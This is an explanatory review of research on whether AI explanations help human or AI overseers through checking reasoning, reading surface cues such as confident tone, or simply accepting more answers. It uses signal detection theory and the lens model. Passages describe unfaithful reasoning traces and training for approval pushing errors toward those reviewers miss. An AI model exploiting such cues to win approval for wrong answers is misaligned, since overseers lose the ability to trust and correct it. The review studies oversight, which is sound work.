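# When AI explanations help overseers for the wrong reasons

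## How an explanation can raise an overseer's accuracy

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether its output is correct or acceptable. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI model. The job is easy when the overseer could have produced the answer without help, and hard when the system draws on knowledge the overseer lacks. For example, someone may have to approve a program without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run. AI systems usually give reasons for their answers, and overseers often judge the answers more accurately when they can see those reasons. Researchers disagree about why. Overseers may be following the reasoning and finding mistakes in it, responding to surface features that tend to accompany correct answers, or approving more answers from a system that is mostly right.

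### The oversight setting

The hard case is scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also requires the oversight mechanism to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

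An overseer's verdict can serve two purposes. In everyday use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. During training, developers turn verdicts into a reward and adjust the model to earn more of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both human and AI feedback as common sources of that reward. The problem statement in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the difficulty that raters' judgments steer the model's training even though the raters know less about the task than the model does, and any AI assistants helping them are also weaker than the model.

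To study whether explanations make overseers more accurate, experimenters need questions with known answers. In a "sandwiching" experiment, the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, and the participants have to get reliable answers out of it without expert help. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used published answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat freely with an unreliable assistant before answering. On difficult exam questions, they scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at its best, and participants with the model scored 75%. On questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. The samples were small (four participants per task in the final analysis), and participants saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. Bowman and colleagues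 also saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible. We can't tell from the scores alone what participants were doing when the assistant helped them.

### Sound explanations and faithful ones

Researchers use "explanation" in different senses. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the supporting details given with an answer to explain why it is correct, though not necessarily why the model gave it. This includes written justifications, reasoning traces (the text a model generates before its final answer), summaries of those traces, and highlighted evidence. Researchers in explainable AI have often used the word more narrowly, for a description of how the model itself works, and explanations in that sense need different tests.

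An explanation is sound when its steps are true and support the answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models logic problems built from operators with unfamiliar names, and found 31 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, got every step right and then gave the wrong answer. An overseer who checked only the steps would have approved all 31. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the validity of the reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer, which allows for the reverse case, a right answer with an invalid derivation. A careful checker may reject that answer, so checking has its own characteristic errors even when the overseer does it well.

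An explanation can be sound without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that reasoning text often presents a valid path to the answer that need not be the computation the model ran. They give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems, by writing down 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. Each number is correct and the program needs the earlier ones to compute 42, but a reader could not be certain of the rule from the list alone.

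An explanation can also be faithful but worthless as an argument. Suppose a question comes with a planted hint that the answer is B, and the model truthfully writes that it chose B because of the hint. Experimenters use such hints to measure faithfulness by counting how often the reasoning mentions the hint when it changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

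An overseer who only has to decide whether an answer is right needs the explanation to be sound. A valid proof shows that the answer is right, however the model produced the proof. Faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning matters when the overseer wants to draw conclusions about the system, such as whether it will handle the next case the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court that sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the grounds for the prediction matter legally.

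### Three routes to a better score

*Checking* is the route that designers of oversight usually hope for. The overseer reads the steps, compares them with what they know or can look up, and rejects the answer if a step is false or fails to support it. One question in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The wrong response was yes, and its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. A participant did the division, got about 50%, and saw that the answer was wrong. Because the explanation included both figures, the participant needed no prior knowledge of South American demography.

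*Cue reading* requires much less. A cue is any observable feature from which an overseer infers correctness, such as length, a confident tone or the absence of contradictions. According to AISI's agenda, people who aren't experts can judge whether an expert is trustworthy from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message. Cue reading works if such features do accompany correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg give an extreme example, an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will do better with these highlights than without them, because the nicer-looking ones come with the right answers. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its decision, so they give users no real reasons to check.

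*Accepting more* of a system's answers requires no attention to the content of its explanations. If the system is usually right, an overseer who accepts its answers more often will usually score better, and the mere presence of an explanation can make an overseer do so. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 28 of the 308 participants wrote that they had departed from the model's answer when it came without an explanation; one found a bare answer "too hard to trust". Accepting more could also explain gains in older studies of explainable AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had raised people's accuracy and found that the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% unaided and 75% with the AI's help, but would have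 scored 87%, the AI's own accuracy, by agreeing with it every time.

The sandwiching result is open to a similar reading. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts from Bowman's experiment and suggest that part of the gain on exam questions comes from participants following a simple rule, which is to answer the question if they know the answer and otherwise go with the model. A person and a model combined this way can score higher than either would alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. The evidence is indirect. Participants who got a question right had on average exchanged fewer messages with the model, but this might also mean that the question was easier. The rule also cannot account for the results on the story questions, because the time limit kept participants from knowing the answers.

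### Telling better judgment from readier acceptance

Accuracy lumps these routes together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates part of what accuracy hides. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, apply it to the judging of AI answers. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts. The false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts. From these come two quantities:

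d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Suppose each answer gives the overseer some impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions from right answers form one bell curve, and those from wrong answers form an overlapping curve of the same width. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the curves' centres. The criterion, c, is the overseer's threshold for accepting an answer, measured from the midpoint between the curves. When c is negative, the threshold is low, so the overseer accepts more answers, both right and wrong.

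Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Without explanations, the overseer accepts 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 90% and 70%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 68 | 78 |
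| d' | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.90 |

Accuracy rises by ten points only because the overseer accepts answers more readily. The overseer tells right answers from wrong ones no better than before and catches half as many errors. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would call the explanations a success, but an overseer who accepted all 100 answers unread would have scored 80.

The gain also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right only half the time and the overseer behaved the same way, the lower bar would reduce the overseer's accuracy from 65% to 60%. The lower bar improves accuracy only when the model is right more than 60% of the time, and it reduces accuracy when the model is right less often than that. Two experiments with different mixes of right and wrong answers can therefore give opposite results even if the overseers judged in the same way.

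Cai and colleagues found something similar when they had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images. Plausible explanations lowered the average criterion without clearly changing average d'. Slightly more than half of the answers in the main test set were wrong. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, but the share of wrong answers the judges caught fell by far more.

A lower bar is not always a mistake. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, model the taking of AI advice in the same terms and show that when the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice improves the joint result. Across ten datasets they found people too stubborn on average: when the AI disagreed with them and was correct, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. An explanation that wore down some of that resistance would do good. (In the datasets where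 the AI did explain itself, though, Berger and colleagues saw no consistent change in either d' or c.)

Whether the overseer's bar for accepting answers is too low depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI-assisted work as a detection task and defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. In the worked example, the explanations lead the overseer to accept 16 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the explanations help overall. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the overseer was better off without them. The ratio is presumably near one for a film recommendation, but it could be in the hundreds for a safety review.

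d' can distinguish better judgment from readier acceptance, but not checking from cue reading, because both can raise it. The users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter would have an excellent d', but only as long as punctuation marks go with wrong answers. A different system, or an update to the same one, could suddenly break that link. Someone who does the division on the Brazil question is much less exposed to such a change, because whether the figures support the answer doesn't depend on which system wrote it.

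That exposure matters most when verdicts feed back into training, where two overseers with the same score today can get quite different results later. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, approval does not indicate correctness, and that training for approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If overseers reward a confident tone, training will produce one on wrong answers as well as right ones. If an overseer accepts nearly everything, the verdicts carry almost no information, so the system learns little from them, and the problem becomes harder to notice as the system improves.

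Researchers take four positions on how explanations influence overseers. Some think that overseers, or enough of them, check the reasoning. Others think overseers read cues, a view with roots in the lens model, a psychological account of how people infer what they cannot observe from signs that accompany it. A third group thinks overseers mostly defer to an adviser they expect to be right. A fourth thinks that how explanations influence overseers hardly matters as long as decisions improve. These groups disagree about whether explanations raise d' at all, whether any rise lasts after the cues change or an AI is trained against the judge, and whether debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing verdicts, makes overseers weigh the reasons.

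## The case that overseers check the reasoning

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Suppose someone wants to colour a large map in three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Nobody knows a method that finds such a colouring quickly for every map, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each border once. On the view that overseers check the reasoning, a good explanation works like the finished colouring, letting overseers judge answers they could not have produced in the time they had. It also helps them reject wrong answers, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a false step or a gap, which overseers can find only if the argument is written out.

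If overseers check the reasoning, explanations should lead them to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so d' should rise. Their verdicts should depend on whether an explanation is sound, even when its tone and length stay the same. They should also check less when checking takes more effort. Researchers have tested this last prediction most directly.

### When checking is worth the effort

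By 2023, most experiments had found that explanations either did nothing to stop people accepting wrong AI advice or made the problem worse. Researchers tended to blame cognitive bias or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue instead that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. An explanation changes that decision only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. In many earlier experiments, the explanations had not done this. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

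Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. In the smallest mazes (10 by 10), the path made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, since following a line is hardly easier than solving a small maze. They had also expected an effect in the medium mazes but didn't find one.

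In a second experiment, participants read the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze instead of seeing it drawn. The list contained everything they needed to catch every mistake, but using it was tedious. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

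Checking may add little to an overseer's earnings. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an AI that is right 80% of the time already earns 80% of the bonus, so perfect checking can add at most the other 20%, or ten cents a maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, perfect checking would add half a cent at the higher rate. So if the cost-benefit account is correct, overseers will check less as they notice systems improving, unless explanations also become easier to check or mistakes have worse consequences.

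It's less clear how well the maze results carry over to real oversight. Vasconcelos and colleagues call the paths "perfect" explanations because a right suggestion always came with a valid path and a wrong one with a visible violation. A language model's argument for a wrong answer rarely has such an obvious flaw. Cue reading could also explain one of their results. In an exploratory condition, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. Some of them may have looked at the wall where the colour changed, but anyone who had only learned that blue means wrong would have done just as well.

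### What makes an answer verifiable

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let them verify the answer. Most explanations in older research did not let people do this. Suppose a system calls a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced it. The highlighted words may praise the special effects in a review that ends by calling the film terrible, and a person would have to read the whole review to know. But if a system answers where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace, a person can verify the answer by reading that sentence, provided the text comes from a trusted source.

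Verifiability also depends on the question. A valid path proves that a maze has a solution, but an invalid path doesn't rule one out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, the shortest path to one exit is little use without the shortest paths to the other two.

Their thought experiment shows how checking the AI's answers differs from simply accepting more of them. An AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, while a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the explanations let this person tell perfectly when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and do the rest themselves, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. This is a small gain over working alone, but it is possible even though the AI is wrong 90% of the time. If the same explanations led someone to accept more answers whether or not they were right, that person's accuracy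 would fall far below 80%.

As evidence, Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and AI together outperformed each alone. The pair did so in all five results where the explanation enabled verification. Of the other 24 results, 21 show no such gain and three are ambiguous, because the pair also outperformed each alone when the person saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld judged verifiability themselves, already knowing the outcomes, and some of their classifications are debatable. They count explanations about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment and verifiable in Bowman's sandwiching experiment, where participants could question the model. Recchia's reanalysis also raises doubts about whether verification produced all of the gain in Bowman's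 experiment.

Newer work gives more support to the claim that explanations make checking more efficient than to the claim that they make it better. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers with the source document alone, with retrieved passages, or with an explanation from a language model. Both aids made people more efficient without reducing their accuracy, but the explanations increased reliance on the AI while the passages reduced it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well justifications help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It concludes that to help more, justifications need outside information suited to the domain, not just a model's fluent defence of its own answer.

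### How people evaluate arguments

Psychologists had studied a similar question in human groups and found that when a problem has a provably right answer, a group usually adopts it if one member has found it. The other members don't need to be able to solve the problem, but they must know enough to recognise a solution. The psychologist Mercier argues that people evaluate arguments differently from how they produce them, and that reasoning improves with more evaluation.

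In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant. The arguments for right and wrong answers were similar in length and had no markers of confidence. Students switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

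One control experiment by Trouche and colleagues comes close to separating checking from cue reading. Participants read that Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 50 people who got this wrong, 21 switched to "yes" after reading an argument for each answer. For another set of participants, the researchers changed only the question, to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. This makes "cannot be determined" the correct answer, and the argument for "yes" no longer works. Only one of 26 people switched to "yes".

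The arguments were the same in both versions, so their style can't explain the difference. People must have noticed whether the argument fitted the question. This is the best evidence in this literature that people check the reasoning, but the flaw was probably easy to spot, because the argument supported a claim that the new question didn't ask about. The result is weaker evidence that people would find a false premise in the middle of a long derivation.

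Argument also mattered more than confidence when people talked face to face. In an experiment with students in Switzerland, 11 groups had at least one member who had already solved the puzzle. All 11 settled on the right answer, even though in four of them the most confident member had not solved it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spreads through a large group when people can discuss it, but spreads little or not at all when they can only show each other their answers. An overseer who sees an AI's answer without any reasons is in roughly the same position as people who see only each other's answers.

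Even under these favourable conditions, people made many mistakes. More than half of the Paris students who had a wrong answer kept it after reading a sound argument of a sentence or two. Longer AI reasoning seems even harder to judge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning chains with controlled errors and found that participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's output, even when the reasoning was flawed. When a step was missing, some readers assumed it was too obvious to mention.

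### Language-model explanations on LSAT problems

The best recent result for this view comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten four-option logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. All the students saw answers from ChatGPT-5, an OpenAI model, which got four of the ten problems wrong. The students were in four groups of 20. One group saw only the answers, one also saw explanations by the same model, one also saw explanations by human experts, and one also saw the model's stated probability for each option. "Recovery" in the table means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

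| What students saw | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations made students more likely to agree with right answers and to recover from wrong ones. The students who saw them were also the only group to score above 60%, the score a student could have got by always agreeing with the AI.

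A greater willingness to accept the AI's answers is unlikely to explain this pattern. The figures don't give d' directly, because a student could reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose a different wrong one. But students who saw the model's explanations accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers, so their d' was about 1.17 or higher. To match that, the answer-only group would have needed to accept fewer than 20% of the wrong answers and choose a different wrong option more than half the time. The published figures don't rule this out, but it would be strange for people who accepted 62.5% of the right answers.

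It's much harder to tell whether the students were checking the reasoning or reading cues, partly because there is little data on mistakes. The recovery figures are 38 of 80 judgments with the model's explanations and 22 of 80 without, all on the same four problems. If the explanation gave away the error on just one of those problems, that could account for most of the difference.

A further complication is that Cohen and colleagues asked the model to write a sentence or two about how each option related to the argument in the problem. Students therefore saw an analysis of the right option even when the model had chosen a different one. Some may have used that analysis to solve the problem without finding a flaw in the case for the model's answer. That would be real help with the reasoning, but an overseer who sees only a defence of one answer wouldn't get it.

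Results from the other two groups provide some evidence about cues. The model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. So the model's numerical confidence was not a useful cue, though its wording might still have been more hesitant when it was wrong. The expert explanations came from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who wrote the explanations for wrong options to match the tone and brevity of those for right options. This should have made tone and length useless as cues, and accuracy in that group was only seven points higher than in the answer-only group. The model's explanations may have helped more because they contained cues that the experts' explanations lacked, or because they were more informative. Cohen and colleagues did not vary soundness and style separately,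 so their design can't distinguish checking the reasoning from reading cues.

Another result in the same paper fits well with the idea that explanations help less when they take more effort to check. In one experiment, 100 students worked on visual puzzles that ask for the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Seeing an AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it, but written explanations gave no significant further improvement. Students who read them recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes. When 27 other students saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards, the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Turning sentences back into shapes takes effort, as does turning a list of directions into a path through a maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they also used a different model for these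 explanations (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so the type of puzzle may not be the whole reason.

### What the overseer has to know already

Overseers need some intuitions about a task to check a model's explanation against. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who has seen the model's answer, but has no intuitions about the task, cannot learn anything more about whether the answer is right from an explanation derived only from the model. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The alien can learn from a highlight on "basketball" that the model associates this string with sport, but not whether the model is right to do so.

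The proof assumes that the model's answer already makes the best use of all the information the model has. Language models' answers don't always do this. On the Brazil question, for example, the figures in the model's explanation contradicted its answer. The overseer still needs some knowledge to spot such a contradiction, but arithmetic or logic may be enough.

When people lack that knowledge, they tend to agree with the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues asked participants to predict people's incomes from their age and education, and showed them a model's prediction and which feature had influenced it more. Some participants saw the features labeled only "A" and "B", so they couldn't judge whether the model was relying on the right one. Those participants agreed with the model more often.

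In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes or guessed professions from short biographies. People overrode the AI when they already had a strong sense of the answer, when an explanation relied on features they thought were wrong, or when they saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that case. People with weak intuitions examined the explanations more closely and usually went with the AI if they found nothing clearly wrong. One participant who knew little about the occupation in question said of an explanation, "Doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and deferred to the AI.

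The outcomes depended heavily on what participants knew beforehand. Each participant had first judged every case without the AI. With explanations that showed the weight of each feature, participants finished with the right answer in only 3 of 47 cases when both they and the AI had started out wrong. When only the AI had started out wrong, they finished with the right answer in 13 of 31 cases, so they abandoned correct judgments more often than they kept them. Other explanations showed two similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the true answers. With these, participants finished with the right answer in 10 of 40 cases when both had started out wrong, and in 24 of 38 when only the AI had. The numbers are small, but they fit the theory, because the past cases provided information about the truth that did not come from the model. Not all of the successes reflect checking, though, because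 many came when the AI had been wrong on both past cases, which is a cue that it may be wrong again.

The hardest case for this view is an overseer who benefits from explanations without knowing how to solve the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) separates participants by whether they knew how to solve the problems they were judging. Those who did could verify answers without help, and with only a summary of the model's reasoning they performed very well and seldom trusted wrong answers. But participants with no idea how to solve a problem also did much better with explanations than with the bare solution. They may have followed an argument they could never have found, as the view predicts, or they may have read cues or accepted more answers from a model that was often right. These participants accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations gave points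 for and against an answer than when they summarized the reasoning, perhaps because the participants could not have come up with the objections themselves.

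## The case that overseers read cues: the lens model

If overseers read cues, they can benefit from explanations even when they don't know how to solve the problem. Changing a cue, such as length or tone, should change their verdicts even when the reasoning stays the same. Their accuracy should also depend on how closely the cues correlate with correctness, so even careful overseers would do badly when that correlation is weak. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1950s with a framework called the lens model.

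### How the lens model works

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that people usually can't observe the thing they need to judge, and have to infer it from cues that only sometimes accompany it. A doctor infers cancer from symptoms, and a manager guesses from an interview how well a candidate will do the job. In diagrams of his lens model, lines spread from the thing being judged to the cues and come together at the judgment, like light passing through a lens.

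For an overseer, the hidden state is whether the answer is correct. Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and correctness in a given set of answers, and cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the overseer's verdicts. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.) If hedged answers are usually wrong but the overseer ignores hedging, then hedging has high validity and no utilisation. If the overseer prefers long answers, but they are right no more often than short ones, length has utilisation but no validity. Validity can change with a new model, new questions or further training, even if the overseer's habits stay the same.

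### The lens model equation

Suppose a researcher has 200 AI answers, knows which are correct, and has an overseer's rating of each. The researcher scores every answer on a few cues, such as length, stated confidence and number of contradictions, and then fits two formulas, each a weighted sum of the cues. One formula predicts correctness as well as possible, and the other predicts the overseer's ratings. The lens model equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, trace to a 1964 paper by Tucker, connects the two:

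r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the overseer's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the ratings and correctness.
- Re is how well the cues predict correctness when the best formula combines them. The "e" stands for environment.
- Rs is how well the same cues predict the overseer's ratings. It is high when the overseer applies one rule to these cues consistently.
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It equals 1 if the overseer weighs the cues in the same proportions as the best formula for correctness.
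- C is the correlation between what the two formulas fail to predict.

For an overseer with Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.9 and G = 0.95, the cue part of the equation is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.51. If C is zero, that is the overseer's total accuracy. If C is 0.3, the other part adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.10, for a total of about 0.62. Even a C of 1 would add only about 0.35, because ratings that follow the cues this closely vary little with anything else.

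Checking might show up in C. A short, hesitant answer may be right even though the formula for correctness predicts that it is wrong and the formula for ratings predicts that the overseer will reject it. If the overseer works through the argument and accepts the answer, the rating and the answer's actual correctness are both higher than predicted. C will be positive if this happens often.

But a positive C doesn't prove that the overseer checked anything. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any list of cues and however the overseer arrived at the ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that C can differ from zero because the researcher left out a cue, or because people use the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. For example, an overseer might be responding to neat formatting that nobody scored, or might have learned that answers of middling length are the most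 reliable. An overseer who already knows the answer will also raise C, without needing to read the explanation.

A low C doesn't rule out checking either. If "contradicts itself" is on the list of cues, finding contradictions by doing the arithmetic counts as reading a cue. The equation divides accuracy into the part the listed cues can account for and the part they can't. Whether that matches the division between cue reading and checking depends on the list.

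### Why people are bad at spotting lies

The best-known use of the equation on a problem like oversight is in lie detection. People judging whether a statement is a lie or the truth are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Researchers had suggested that people look for the wrong signs, or that liars give off few signs. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested both explanations with four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies.

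People are poor at identifying the cues they use to judge whether someone is lying. In an earlier survey, the most common belief about liars in 51 of 58 countries was that they avoid eye contact. Yet the correlation between a speaker's eye contact and people's suspicion was only −0.15. Suspicion correlated much more strongly with how incompetent speakers seemed (0.59) and how inconsistent their statements seemed (0.49). This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask overseers why they trusted an explanation.

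Hartwig and Bond then compared validity with utilisation for 57 cues. The table shows the cues that most resemble features of AI-written text. A positive number means more of the cue goes with lying (validity) or with being judged to be lying (utilisation).

| Cue | Validity | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of response | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Amount of detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
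| Internal inconsistency | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Uncertain-sounding voice | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Across all 57 cues, validity and utilisation had a correlation of 0.59. In 25 samples where the same researchers had measured both, it was 0.72. So people mostly lean in the right direction. They also lean much harder than the cues deserve, since the average size of the correlations was 0.25 for utilisation and 0.09 for validity. Seeming competent is the most worrying row for anyone who oversees fluent AI systems, because it affected people's judgments more than any other cue in the table and had almost nothing to do with lying. (That validity figure comes from only 90 speakers, though, so it is uncertain.)

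For combinations of cues, Hartwig and Bond estimated Re at 0.36 and Rs at 0.63. The typical accuracy in earlier research was 0.21. Assuming that C is zero, G must be about 0.93:

0.21 = 0.93 × 0.36 × 0.63

On these figures, teaching people which cues to use would achieve very little, since even perfect matching would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Perfect consistency would raise it to about 0.33. If the cues were twice as informative, accuracy would double to 0.42 with no change in how people judge. Hartwig and Bond conclude that the way to improve lie detection is to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently rather than to train the judges, for instance by questioning them better.

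The figure of 0.93 depends heavily on C being zero, and nobody had measured C for lie detection. Hartwig and Bond acknowledge this and calculate that G would fall to between 0.73 and 0.86 if C were as large as it typically is in other judgments (0.02 to 0.06). Karelaia and Hogarth found a higher average C, 0.13, in studies where people had to find the cues for themselves, as they do when listening for lies. With that value, G would be only about 0.51. The correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 don't depend on C being zero, so they still support the claim that people mostly use the right cues, but the equation alone can't establish it.

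### Judgments with better cues

Lie detection is unusually hard. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled lens-model results from 78 papers and 259 sets of conditions, covering laboratory tasks and judgments in the field. Average accuracy was 0.55, with Re at 0.79, Rs at 0.80, G at 0.81 and C at 0.05. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 sets of conditions from 86 papers, and its averages are almost the same. People in these studies were worse at matching the cues than Hartwig and Bond's lie-catchers appear to be, but they were more accurate because the cues predicted the outcomes better.

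Karelaia and Hogarth found that matching was worse with more cues, with G averaging 0.88 for two or three cues and 0.71 for more than three. AI explanations have dozens of features an overseer might notice. They also found that telling people how the cues relate to the truth improved their use of the cues, but found no evidence that telling them whether each judgment was right did so. If this carries over, overseers won't learn to read AI explanations well just by finding out afterwards which answers were wrong.

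Experts in the sample were no more accurate than novices overall, but their average C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. This might be because experts notice things that researchers don't think to measure, or because they combine the cues in more complicated ways.

A further result is evidence against the idea that human judgment adds much beyond the cues. Replacing a judge with a formula that predicts the judge's own ratings loses whatever the judge knew that the cues missed, but it also removes the judge's inconsistency. On average, the formula's accuracy was about 0.64, against 0.55 for the people it imitated. An overseer whose approvals a formula could reproduce and improve on would be hard to justify as a check on AI systems. However, most of these tasks involved estimating something from a handful of measurements, with no argument to check, so C may well be higher for explanations.

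The averages should be read with some caution. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other distortions from study design, which may have biased their estimates of how much results vary between studies.

### Applying the model to AI systems

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, adapt Brunswik's ideas in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. Users can't directly observe how trustworthy a system is, so they judge it from cues such as accuracy figures in a manual, the look of the interface, a company's logo or an explanation of an output. For that judgment to be accurate, the cues have to be relevant (associated with actual trustworthiness, which corresponds to Brunswik's validity) and available, and the user has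 to detect them and utilise them with the right weight. People often trust a system more when it has a human-like manner, but this cue can fail on relevance because developers can give any system such a manner, regardless of how capable it is.

Separating detection from utilisation is useful in practice. An overseer who accepts a self-contradictory explanation may have missed the contradiction, or may have seen it and thought it unimportant. Highlighting contradictions would help only in the first case.

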